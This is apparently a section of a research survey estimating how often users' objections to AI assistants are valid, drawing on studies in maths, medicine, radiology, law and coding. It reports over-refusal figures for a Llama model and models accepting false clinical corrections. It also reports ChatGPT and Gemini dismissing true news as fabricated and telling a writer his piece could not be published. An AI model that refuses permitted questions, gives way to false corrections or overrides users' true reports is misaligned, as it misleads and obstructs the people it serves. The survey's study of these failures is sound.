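*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people's answers with and without an AI on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The questions covered three levels of maths, basic physics, and moral scenarios, in which the reader decides whether characters in short stories did something clearly wrong.

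In the main study, 650 online workers each answered some questions alone and nine more with a chatbot's help, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Some participants had to answer each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot, while others went straight to it. Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times without a person involved.

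The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The ranges cover the two groups of people, one for each model. The figures for people with an AI are for those who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78–81% | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41–45% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
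| College maths | 28–40% | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Basic physics | 46–55% | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73–79% | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o's error rate was 1% in elementary maths and 27% in college maths, so no single share of valid objections applies to all of maths.

Chang and colleagues measured how often people caught the AI's mistakes by having GPT-4o identify conversations where the chatbot's last answer was wrong but the person still chose the right one. They charted these by subject and model as a share of all conversations. People corrected Llama much more often than they corrected GPT-4o.

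That doesn't mean people were more alert when using Llama, because it gave more wrong answers for them to correct.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. In the moral scenarios, Llama alone was right 49% of the time, but people using it were right 72% of the time. If Llama was equally accurate in the chats, people must have chosen the right answer in at least 23 of every 51 conversations where Llama was wrong, or 45%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 13% in physics and 8% in college maths, but the accuracy gains in those two subjects were small enough to be due to chance.

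The estimate is shaky because people's questions sometimes led the model to give better answers. When a person used a model's help to correctly answer a question that the model almost always got wrong alone, the model had given them the right answer nearly half the time. Still, it makes sense that people caught the most errors in the moral scenarios. Without help, people did better than Llama on these questions, and they could compare its answer with their own judgement.

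In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues didn't report how often people rejected correct answers, so the share of valid objections can't be calculated. The closest figures cover conversations in which a person got a question wrong with a model's help, although the model always got it right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of more than 300 such conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Llama had given the right answer in 23% of 116 conversations. People therefore turned down a correct answer in well over 100 conversations, but calculating a false-objection rate would require the total number of correct answers the models gave.

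The count of corrections also leaves out people who rightly rejected the chatbot's answer but then chose another wrong one. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, that happened in about a quarter of justified rejections.

Confidence is also hard to compare between subjects. Within each subject, people who felt more confident were right more often. But people who were "very confident" about a physics question did slightly worse than those who were "somewhat confident" about elementary maths. If people object when they feel sure, they may be wrong more often in physics than in elementary maths, even when equally confident.

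Both models date from 2024, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a repeat of the study would probably find fewer corrections even if people were just as good at spotting errors.

### What is known about each subject?

For most subjects, researchers have measured only part of what is needed to calculate the share of valid objections.

| Subject | How a user could find an error | What researchers have measured |
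|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and maths | Redo the sum or put the answer back into the problem | Rejections of right and wrong answers |
| Everyday facts | Look it up | Agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Medicine | Compare a dose with the leaflet, ask a pharmacist or have a test | Physicians' rejections of right and wrong advice, and the public's ratings of both |
| Law | Find the statute or case and work out whether it applies | How often people follow answers, right or wrong |
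| Contested claims | Check the factual part, if there is one | No separate figures for right and wrong answers |
| Refusals | Read the developer's published rules or ask another assistant | How satisfied people are |

The disputes Huang graded from real conversations aren't sorted by subject, so any ranking of these subjects by the share of valid objections is an inference, even where one subject's figures come from an experiment.

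### Are people better at spotting errors in some subjects?

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared three subjects. Each of the 5,151 American adults in the study saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

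The wrong answers contained serious mistakes. One said to water the plant every day, one multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and one gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Yet the average rating was 3.63 for wrong answers and 3.78 for right ones.

That gap is 0.16 of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve and people objected to the 20% of right answers they trusted least, they would object to about 25% of the wrong ones. If 10% of answers were wrong, only about 12% of those objections would be valid.

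People rated the medical answers lower than the other two, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their extra suspicion would lead to more objections in medicine, but about 12% of them would still be valid. This comparison is based on data from only one question per subject.

People may be more careful with their own health. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information. If people also check medical and legal answers more often, their objections to those answers should be more reliable than the screenshot experiment suggests.

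### Everyday facts

Facts seem easy to check because anyone can search the web. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and let them consult any other source. The odds that a person agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong.

If people rejected 20% of right answers, those odds would mean they rejected about 43% of wrong ones. They would then be right in 19% of their rejections if 10% of answers were wrong, and in only 8% if 4% were wrong, which is the error rate Alnasser and colleagues found for current models on short factual questions.

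Participants had a search engine, but only 82 looked up all six questions on ordinary websites, and 63 looked up none. People who visited more of these websites weren't more accurate, though people who consulted other AI tools were. When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models answered most of them correctly. The researchers therefore wrote unusually tricky questions on which online sources conflict. A search should help more with typical facts, such as a shop's opening hours.

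Some facts also change. Suriname had the most forest per person of any country during the experiment, but Guyana later overtook it, so a user who corrects "Suriname" to "Guyana" today would be right.

### Medicine and law

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, physicians resisted the advice 64.6% of the time. They failed to adopt correct advice 35.7% of the time when their first answer was wrong.

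Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. Together, these figures suggest that physicians were right in about 40% of the disagreements that remained, excluding cases where both sides were wrong. Patients know less medicine, so their objections to medical facts are probably valid less often, but this experiment didn't test patients.

The experiment also shows why an answer that looks easy to check may not produce better objections. In these cases, physicians resisted 92% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice when it had no supporting citation, and 35% and 23% when it had one. Either way, they were about one and a half times as likely to resist wrong advice as right advice. Citations would therefore greatly reduce objections but, if the error rate stayed the same, barely change the share that are valid.

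In law, the evidence covers only how often people follow an answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which people relied on strongly worded legal answers 83.3% of the time. They relied on maths answers 6.8 percentage points more often than on legal ones. These figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether the extra suspicion of legal answers was justified.

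Even within law, some answers are easier to check than others. A tenant can search for a court case and discover that the assistant invented it, but may need a lawyer to tell whether a real case applies to their lease. Users who say a case is invented should therefore be right more often than users who dispute an interpretation.

Models probably make more mistakes when advising a particular patient or tenant than they did on Alnasser and colleagues' short questions, because the right advice depends on more details.

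### Contested political and scientific claims

A user's objection can be right or wrong when it concerns a contested question whose answer most experts accept, such as whether vaccines cause autism. If the question depends on values, such as whether a tax is fair, the share of valid objections depends mainly on whose view the researcher adopts.

Even when there is an accepted answer, looking it up may not settle the argument. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news. People also tend to favour sources that agree with them.

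If models are wrong about accepted facts 4% of the time, and users push back as often as they did in Huang's conversations when the assistant contradicted them, about 5% of objections would be valid. This is a guess for contested claims, because neither rate comes from a study of those claims alone. Experiments often avoid contested subjects. For example, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, skipped questions about politics and religion.

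### Refusals

When an assistant refuses to answer, the user has no statement to check. Whether the refusal was justified may depend on the developer's rules, the risk of harm, or whether the assistant had enough information to answer.

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with the true answers. They recognised that the false answers were less accurate, but still found them more satisfying than the refusals. The experiment didn't test whether people could tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

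If users complain equally often about justified and unjustified refusals, the share of complaints that are valid equals the share of refusals that were unjustified. That share depends heavily on the model. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one Llama model refused 57% of the factual questions it should have answered. Suppose one question in ten has no known answer, and the model rightly refuses all of those. About 84% of its refusals would then be unjustified, so about 84% of the complaints would be valid. For a model that refused only 2% of the questions it should have answered, the figure would be about 15%, even if its users complained in the same way.

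## Does it matter who is objecting?

If a pharmacist and a patient each tell an assistant that it has the wrong dose, the pharmacist is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the assistant as well as the pharmacist. Much of the evidence on expertise comes from medicine, where researchers have collected cases of professionals overriding software and have asked other experts who was right.

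### Doctors who override drug warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, a new drug might interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can follow the warning or override it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these overrides. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings, depending on the study. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate varied even more:

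| Type of warning | Appropriate overrides, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–84% |
| Risk to older patients | 14–57% |

Reviewers usually judged an override "appropriate" if the doctor had a good reason for it, such as planning to monitor the patient or knowing that the patient had tolerated the drugs before. A warning could be true and the doctor could still be right to ignore it, so counting only false warnings would give lower figures.

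The choice of doctors also matters. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 200 of them from the doctors who overrode most often. This appears to be the study for which Poly and colleagues report that only 29% of overrides were appropriate. But in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers found 68% of 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate, even though all of them came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

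If software is wrong often enough, people can be right to override it without any expertise. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 warnings for 20 drugs, chosen because doctors often overrode their warnings. Only 28 of the warnings, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed every one without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

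Better software is a harder test of whether experts are right to object. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them first without help and later with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas and gave a risk score. Biopsies or two years of follow-up established who had cancer.

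Goh and colleagues counted how often the radiologists and the AI disagreed and who was right. They don't specify which session the counts come from, but the numbers fit only the session with the AI's help, so the disagreements were overrides. The counts and the radiologists' accuracy together imply that the AI was wrong about 15% of the mammograms. The other rates in this table follow from the same figures:

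| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Radiologist was right | 45% | 37% | 33% |
| Wrong AI results rejected | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| Right AI results rejected | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| Share valid if the AI were wrong 10% of the time | 35% | 28% | 24% |

Consultants were better than junior residents at telling the AI's right results from its wrong ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of their disagreements with it. When two sides disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so a person is right in half of the disagreements only if they are as accurate as the AI overall. The consultants were slightly less accurate, with about 84% of the mammograms right compared with about 85% for the AI.

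The same rule explains much of the difference between mammograms and drug warnings. Doctors are far more accurate than software that raises mostly irrelevant warnings, so most of their overrides are right. The same doctors, with the same skill, would be wrong in most disagreements with an AI that was slightly more accurate than they are.

How often experts are right also depends on what they dispute. Consultants were right in 80% of cases when they saw cancer and the AI didn't, but in only 33% when they dismissed a possible cancer that the AI had flagged. Dismissals would probably be right more often in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and more of the AI's findings would be false alarms.

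Several experts who agree are more reliable than one, though a chatbot user's objection rarely has that kind of support. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports a test on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 (88%). In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture.

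The highest figure, 99.6%, comes from a study with a weaker standard of truth. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed on 546 scans, and a senior radiologist agreed with the original report on all but two of them. The AI may well have been poor, but the senior radiologist knew which findings came from it, and there was no biopsy to confirm who was right. Some disagreements were over a few millimetres in the size of a nodule.

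### Advice that professionals may not have read

In everyday practice, it is harder to tell whether a professional disagreed with the AI or just didn't look. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 online visits to an urgent care clinic. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better in 20.8% of visits, the physicians' decisions better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest. The physician therefore did better in 35% of the visits where reviewers rated one side above the other.

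That could understate how well physicians do when they knowingly reject advice, because many may never have scrolled down far enough to see the AI's recommendations. The reviewers also knew which recommendations were the AI's, and employees of the company that made it took part in the review. The study left out visits in which the AI had too little confidence to give full advice.

Clinicians who ignore an AI's warning don't always disagree with it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, tested an AI that checked clinicians' decisions at Penda's clinics in Nairobi and showed a red alert for serious problems. Penda compared clinicians who could see the alerts with colleagues whose alerts stayed hidden. In the first month, those who could see them left only slightly fewer problems unresolved, though Penda's reviewers found the alerts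 generally sound. Some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. Coaching and feedback then substantially reduced the number of unresolved alerts. Counting every ignored alert as an objection would therefore have included many cases where the clinician hadn't objected.

Professionals also let errors through. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they may have kept out the other 48 (42%) without noticing that they were harmful.

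### Experts and novices in coding and chat

Outside medicine, researchers have studied how expertise affects the outcome of a conversation, but not whether experts' objections are more often valid. The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig et al., 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the specific task, from novice to expert, so an accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert at writing an accounting script if they know exactly which rules it must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

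A session was a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached it 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices were also more likely to give up. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

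These results fit the idea that experts' corrections are better, but experts may also succeed because they give clearer instructions from the start. The expertise ratings are also partly circular, because one of the three signs Claude looked for was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. Someone who keeps "correcting" Claude with false claims could therefore get a higher expertise rating.

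Novices also tended to give up in an older study. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected 511 responses that had dissatisfied 107 users. The most common complaint was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted, but users considered inaccurate information the most serious problem. Users who knew little about language models often did nothing about a bad response or sent the same prompt again. A log of objections would therefore under-represent their complaints, even if these were as justified as other users'.

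Kim and colleagues describe these users' complaints inconsistently, citing inaccuracy in the abstract but overly general or unoriginal answers in the introduction. They also measured knowledge of language models, which is different from knowledge of the subject. A retired nurse, for example, may recognise a dangerous dose without knowing anything about how ChatGPT works.

### Does being sure make a user right?

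Users seem to know that their judgement depends on the subject. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most felt able to judge its accuracy on familiar subjects, though they may have been wrong about that, and others relied on outside checks.

Some evidence suggests that users who are certain are more likely to be right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew the answer immediately made no mistaken rejections. However, the ChatBench results suggest that equally confident people can be less accurate in one subject than in another.

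Even a user whose confidence is well founded can be wrong in most disagreements with an accurate assistant. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time when they feel sure, and the assistant is right 96% of the time. Both answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the user feels sure of every answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the user is right on 36 questions, and only the assistant is right on 96. The user is therefore right in about 27% of their 132 disagreements.

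| How often the user is right when sure | Share of disagreements the user wins if the assistant is 85% accurate | If it is 96% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 14% |
| 90% | 61% | 27% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% |

If the user and the assistant tend to make mistakes on the same questions, a user who is less accurate than the assistant is right in even fewer of their disagreements. But some users will reconsider when they see the assistant disagree. If those who still object mostly have good evidence, their objections will be right more often than the table suggests.

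Users could also tell the assistant how sure they are. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using simulated clinicians and 61 difficult medical cases. GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in its list 75.5% of the time without a clinician's input, but only 65.1% of the time after receiving reasoning from a clinician who had missed that diagnosis. When the clinician's message began by admitting a lack of confidence, this drop disappeared, and GPT-5 still benefited from clinicians whose reasoning was correct.

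Lopez and colleagues added the same admission of doubt whether the clinician was right or wrong, so their experiment shows that expressing doubt changes a model's answers, but not that doubtful clinicians are wrong more often. If mistaken users sound the most certain, a model that gives more weight to certainty will make more mistakes.

### Objections that users don't mean

Some users object without believing the assistant is wrong. They may be joking, testing whether it will back down, or trying to get past a refusal. A tester who replies "that's wrong" to five correct answers has made five invalid objections without being mistaken about anything.

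Ratings of Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3 give a rough upper limit on how many of its users' dislikes were deliberately false. Crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes. They also disliked about 30% of the messages that users had liked, so they would have agreed with about the same share of malicious dislikes of good messages. Even if they had agreed with every sincere dislike, at most about 30% of all dislikes could have been malicious. The true share was probably much lower, because people also disagree honestly.

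In the more recent Stanford study of Claude.ai, hostile intent was the source of friction in only 0.6% of conversations with friction. That figure includes hostile users who never objected to an answer, and it could miss people who were politely testing Claude.

A few users can still greatly change the share of objections that are valid if they object often. Suppose 1,000 sincere users each object once and 40% of them are right. If ten more users each send 30 deliberately false objections, the valid share falls from 40% to 31%, though only 1% of the users are insincere. Someone who could see each user's whole history might spot the ten quickly, but in a single conversation a deliberately false objection can look just like an honest mistake.

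### Could a system tell an expert from a mistaken user?

Two users show how difficult it would be to judge an objection by who is making it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations from PRISM, a collection in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and compared their answers. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing and challenging the chatbot until they caught it inventing something. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received accurate answers and considered them propaganda.

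Most of the conversations involved recommendations, feelings or opinions, and only 12 responses contained factual claims. Nine of those responses had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, users preferred the answer with the most mistakes, so a user who rejects a chatbot's answer may be rejecting the more accurate one.

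The comics expert and the vaccine sceptic both distrusted the chatbot's answers, so distrust alone wouldn't distinguish them. Anthropic's expertise rating might not distinguish them either if both kept correcting the chatbot.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether a model changes its answer after an objection. Simulated clinicians argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one when it was right.

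| Model | Accepted a valid correction | Accepted a false correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every correction, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a valid correction as a false one, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the valid ones.

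If 30% of objections were valid, about 31% of those that GPT-4o accepted would be valid, which is hardly better than accepting them all. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figure would be about 64%, but a developer who kept only the objections GPT-5 accepted would discard most of the valid ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

How a clinician argued also affected the models, and not always sensibly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 43% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 74% when the clinician simply asserted it. But GPT-5 without reasoning gave in more often when the clinician gave reasons (46%) than when the clinician simply asserted the wrong diagnosis (17%). Nearly all the models were less likely to accept an implausible diagnosis than a plausible one, so they were responding at least partly to the medical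 facts.

A system would do better to check the disputed claim than to judge the person making it. Evidence on vaccine safety is easy to find, so even a model without special expertise could detect the vaccine user's error. The comics expert's objection is harder to assess, because a model that invents a comic may lack the reliable information needed to detect its own mistake. It would need to search a catalogue or ask the user for a source. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes to check each claim, and treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time.

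The conversation can still contain useful clues. A user who names the comic's real author and publisher gives the system something to look up, unlike one who just calls an answer propaganda. But misinformed users can also cite names and dates, and an expert may say only "no, that doesn't exist". Even if a system correctly identified the comics expert, that would be little help in judging their claims about vaccines.

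## How often does the user know something the assistant cannot see?

Anyone with enough time can check an objection about Italian comics or vaccine safety, because the facts are public. Other objections depend on private context, and the user may be the only person who can tell that the answer is wrong. No one appears to have counted how often this happens. The nearest figure suggests that about half of complaints wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, but it doesn't measure how many depend on private context.

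### Five kinds of private context

| Kind | What the user asked for | What the assistant didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or taste | Names for a new bakery | The user can't stand puns |
| Personal circumstances | A training plan for a 10 km run | The user has just had a knee operation |
| Files and systems outside the conversation | Code to sort a spreadsheet by date | The spreadsheet stores its dates as text |
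| What happened when the user tried the answer | A way to stop a tap dripping | The user changed the washer and the tap still drips |
| Events after the model's training data ends | A letter to the mayor | The city has elected someone else |

Users are more reliable about some of these than others. Someone who says they wanted a bakery name without a pun can hardly be wrong about that. The person with the spreadsheet may be looking at an old copy. The person with the tap is right that it still drips, but may have fitted the wrong washer. The person with the letter may have read a hoax about the election.

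Recent events, such as election results, are also unusual because they are public, so a researcher can look them up. That isn't possible for a user's personal preferences.

Users sometimes leave these facts out because they don't know them yet. *SWE-WhatIf* lists what developers wanted in 89 recorded coding sessions and the criteria for satisfying each request. The median session had 10 criteria, but in 32 of the 58 sessions it used to compare agents, the developer's opening request stated at most two. In 23 of the 58, the developer would make at least one request only if something particular happened, such as a test failing.

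A good agent could have guessed some of the missing criteria. The researchers inferred some from work the developer accepted, so the developer may never have put them into words. They also chose only sessions in which the developer pushed back at least once, so these opening requests may have left out more than usual.

### How many complaints apply only to one user?

The figure of about half comes from a 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which used Gemini 3 Flash to filter negative feedback from English conversations in ShareLM, a collection of public chat datasets. The filter kept the 47.9% of negative feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The model was instructed to keep feedback that identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or a crucial omission, and to reject feedback that was purely subjective or specific to the user's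 "unique context".

The human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these verdicts, marked 7.3% incorrect, and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 6.7%. Among the verdicts the annotator could judge, the model was wrong about 8% of the time. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 40% or as high as 56%. If it was also wrong about every verdict the annotator couldn't judge, those limits would be 34% and 62%.

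It is tempting to read the other 52.1% as the share of complaints that depend on something the assistant couldn't see. But the model was deciding who would benefit from a correction, which is a different question from who can see that one is needed:

| | Anyone asking would want the correction | Only this user would want it |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider could find the problem** | The answer names the wrong capital | The user said they were vegan, and the recipe contains eggs |
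| **Only the user can see the problem** | The instructions mention a menu that the user's new phone doesn't have | The user hates puns but never said so |

The 52.1% covers the right-hand column, while private context is the bottom row. The 52.1% therefore includes the vegan, whose diet was already in the conversation, and excludes the phone owner.

The personal feedback label also covers both users' tastes and facts the assistant cannot see. A user who wants a shorter answer gets the same label as one whose kidneys can't tolerate the drug the assistant suggested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' guidelines for the annotator illustrate personal feedback mostly with matters of style, such as a preference for bullet points or a request to turn the answer into a poem. If most of the 52.1% is like this, hidden facts are much rarer than the figure suggests.

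Mistaken complaints don't fit either label. A user who insists that Johannesburg is the capital of South Africa hasn't identified an error, but isn't expressing a preference either. The instructions didn't cover this case, so both groups could include mistaken users.

Another part of the same study gives a rough idea of how often users notice something that matters to everyone but that a model would miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve the answers disputed in 1,000 complaints that had passed the filter, with and without seeing the complaint. According to an LLM judge, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. A small model fixed it in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it.

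In 215 of the 1,000 cases, the large model succeeded only when it was given the complaint. These cases make up about a fifth of the complaints that passed the filter, or 10% of all the negative feedback. Some of these users must have had information that was unavailable to the model, while others had noticed an ordinary mistake that it missed. The 10% is a very rough estimate because the judge's verdicts on real complaints agreed only weakly with a human's.

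Adding the 10% to the 52.1% gives about 62%, a generous estimate of how often the user had something to add that the model lacked. This is close to the 61% of Claude.ai conversations with friction in which missing details played a part, but the two figures measure different things. The share that depends on a hidden fact, rather than a preference, could be far lower, and neither study gives a figure for it.

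### Is new information a correction?

Suppose a coding agent writes a program for the latest version of Python, and the developer replies, "Our server only runs 3.9." *SWE-chat* counts messages that supply missing information as corrections, so it would probably count this one. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the answer depends on whether the agent could have found out which version the server runs.

The *SWE-WhatIf* researchers wrote rules for labelling messages and had a GPT model apply them. A message counts as pushback if the developer corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it, or changes the approach because of what the agent did. It doesn't count if the developer accepts the work, gives the next step, answers a question, asks for an explanation or adds "information the agent could not have had".

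"Could not have had" is a stricter test than "was not told". The developer's message about the Python version is a correction if the agent could have read the version in a project file, but new information if the version appears only in an email from the hosting company. The labelling model had access to the conversation and the agent's actions but not the whole project, so it would sometimes have had to guess what was in files the agent never opened.

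Counting messages that supply facts the assistant couldn't have known can greatly change the share of valid objections. Suppose developers send 100 messages about problems with an agent's work. In 60 of them, they criticise how the agent used the information it had, and they are right in 30 of those. In the other 40, they supply a fact that the agent couldn't have known and that makes its work unusable. The share of valid objections is 50% if those 40 messages are excluded and 70% if they are counted as valid.

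| How a researcher treats the 40 messages | Messages counted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60 | 50% |
| Counts them as valid, because the work was no use to the developer | 100 | 70% |
| Counts them as invalid, because the agent had done nothing unreasonable | 100 | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but all three choices are defensible. Leaving the messages out makes sense when comparing agents, since no agent could have done better. Someone who wants to know whether users are right should count the messages as valid, because the output was wrong for the person who asked.

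*SWE-WhatIf* used the codebook to choose where to restart the sessions of 16 participants with different agents. It found pushback in only 6 of the 16, but it considered only messages followed by at least three more exchanges. Its main experiment used other rules, under which a fact that the developer needed to mention at the start but mentioned late could count as friction. The experiment then changed the agent's behaviour only where the agent had contributed to the problem, so friction from a late fact did not necessarily mean the agent was to blame.

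The researchers also point out that the recording doesn't show when developers open files, run tests or consult outside sources. A developer might write "It's still broken" after ten minutes of careful testing or after glancing at a page they forgot to reload. This may be one reason Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about a quarter of the breakdowns they found in coding sessions.

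### When a model denies recent events

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, WIRED asked the search service Perplexity and the free versions of three chatbots that morning why this had happened. ChatGPT and Perplexity both replied that it hadn't.

Three days later, ChatGPT made a similar mistake about María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking it why Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. ChatGPT answered that she had instead won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When Earp pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT said the sentence was factually wrong and should be corrected.

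More evidence doesn't always persuade the assistant. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, published on In That Howling Infinite, describes an exchange in April 2026 in which the writer told ChatGPT about Maduro's capture, listed news organisations that had reported it, and then pasted in a BBC article. ChatGPT called the article fabricated or corrupted. Its reasons included missing spaces around the reporters' names and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT" in the text, both probably the result of copying the page.

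ChatGPT also argued that the capture of a head of state would have been widely reported, and that it could find no reports. The lack of reports would be evidence only if ChatGPT had seen recent news, but its training data ended before the event and it hadn't searched for news of it.

A concession may not last either. *In That Howling Infinite* reprints a post by Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT insisted that the mayor was Eric Adams and gave in only after a long argument. When Gurko wrote about the argument and showed ChatGPT the piece, it replied that Adams was still the mayor and that the piece couldn't be published as written.

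Google's models have made the same kind of mistake about the date. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was March 29, 2025. The model maintained that it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone hypothetical. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy couldn't persuade Gemini 3 in November 2025 that the year was 2025. The model dismissed his news articles and images as AI-generated fakes. Karpathy then realised he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 checked the headlines and apologised.

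In some of these cases, the assistant may have been able to find the truth but didn't look. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again two days after the raid. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had probably not been retrained in those two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistency in when ChatGPT searched. By the *SWE-WhatIf* rule, a user who corrected an assistant with a working search tool would count as pushing back, because the assistant could have found the information.

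All of these users were right, but their cases are weak evidence of how often users are right about recent events, because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that stubbornly denies the truth than about a hoax that they believed and the chatbot didn't. Without a search, a model has no good way to tell a true report of a surprising event from a false one. Instead of first denying the event, it could reasonably have said, "I have no record of that, but it may have happened since my training." The cases do show that users can be right even when an assistant gives detailed reasons for thinking they are wrong.

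### How an outside judge can get it wrong

Suppose a user asks an assistant when their US tax return is due. The assistant says April 15, and the user replies, "That's wrong, I have until June." A judge looks up the deadline, finds April 15, and marks the objection as mistaken.

The user lives in Lisbon, and the IRS automatically gives Americans who live abroad two extra months to file, so the user's deadline is June 15 rather than April 15. The assistant's answer was wrong for the user's own return, but it was reasonable because most people who file US tax returns live in the United States and the user hadn't mentioned Portugal.

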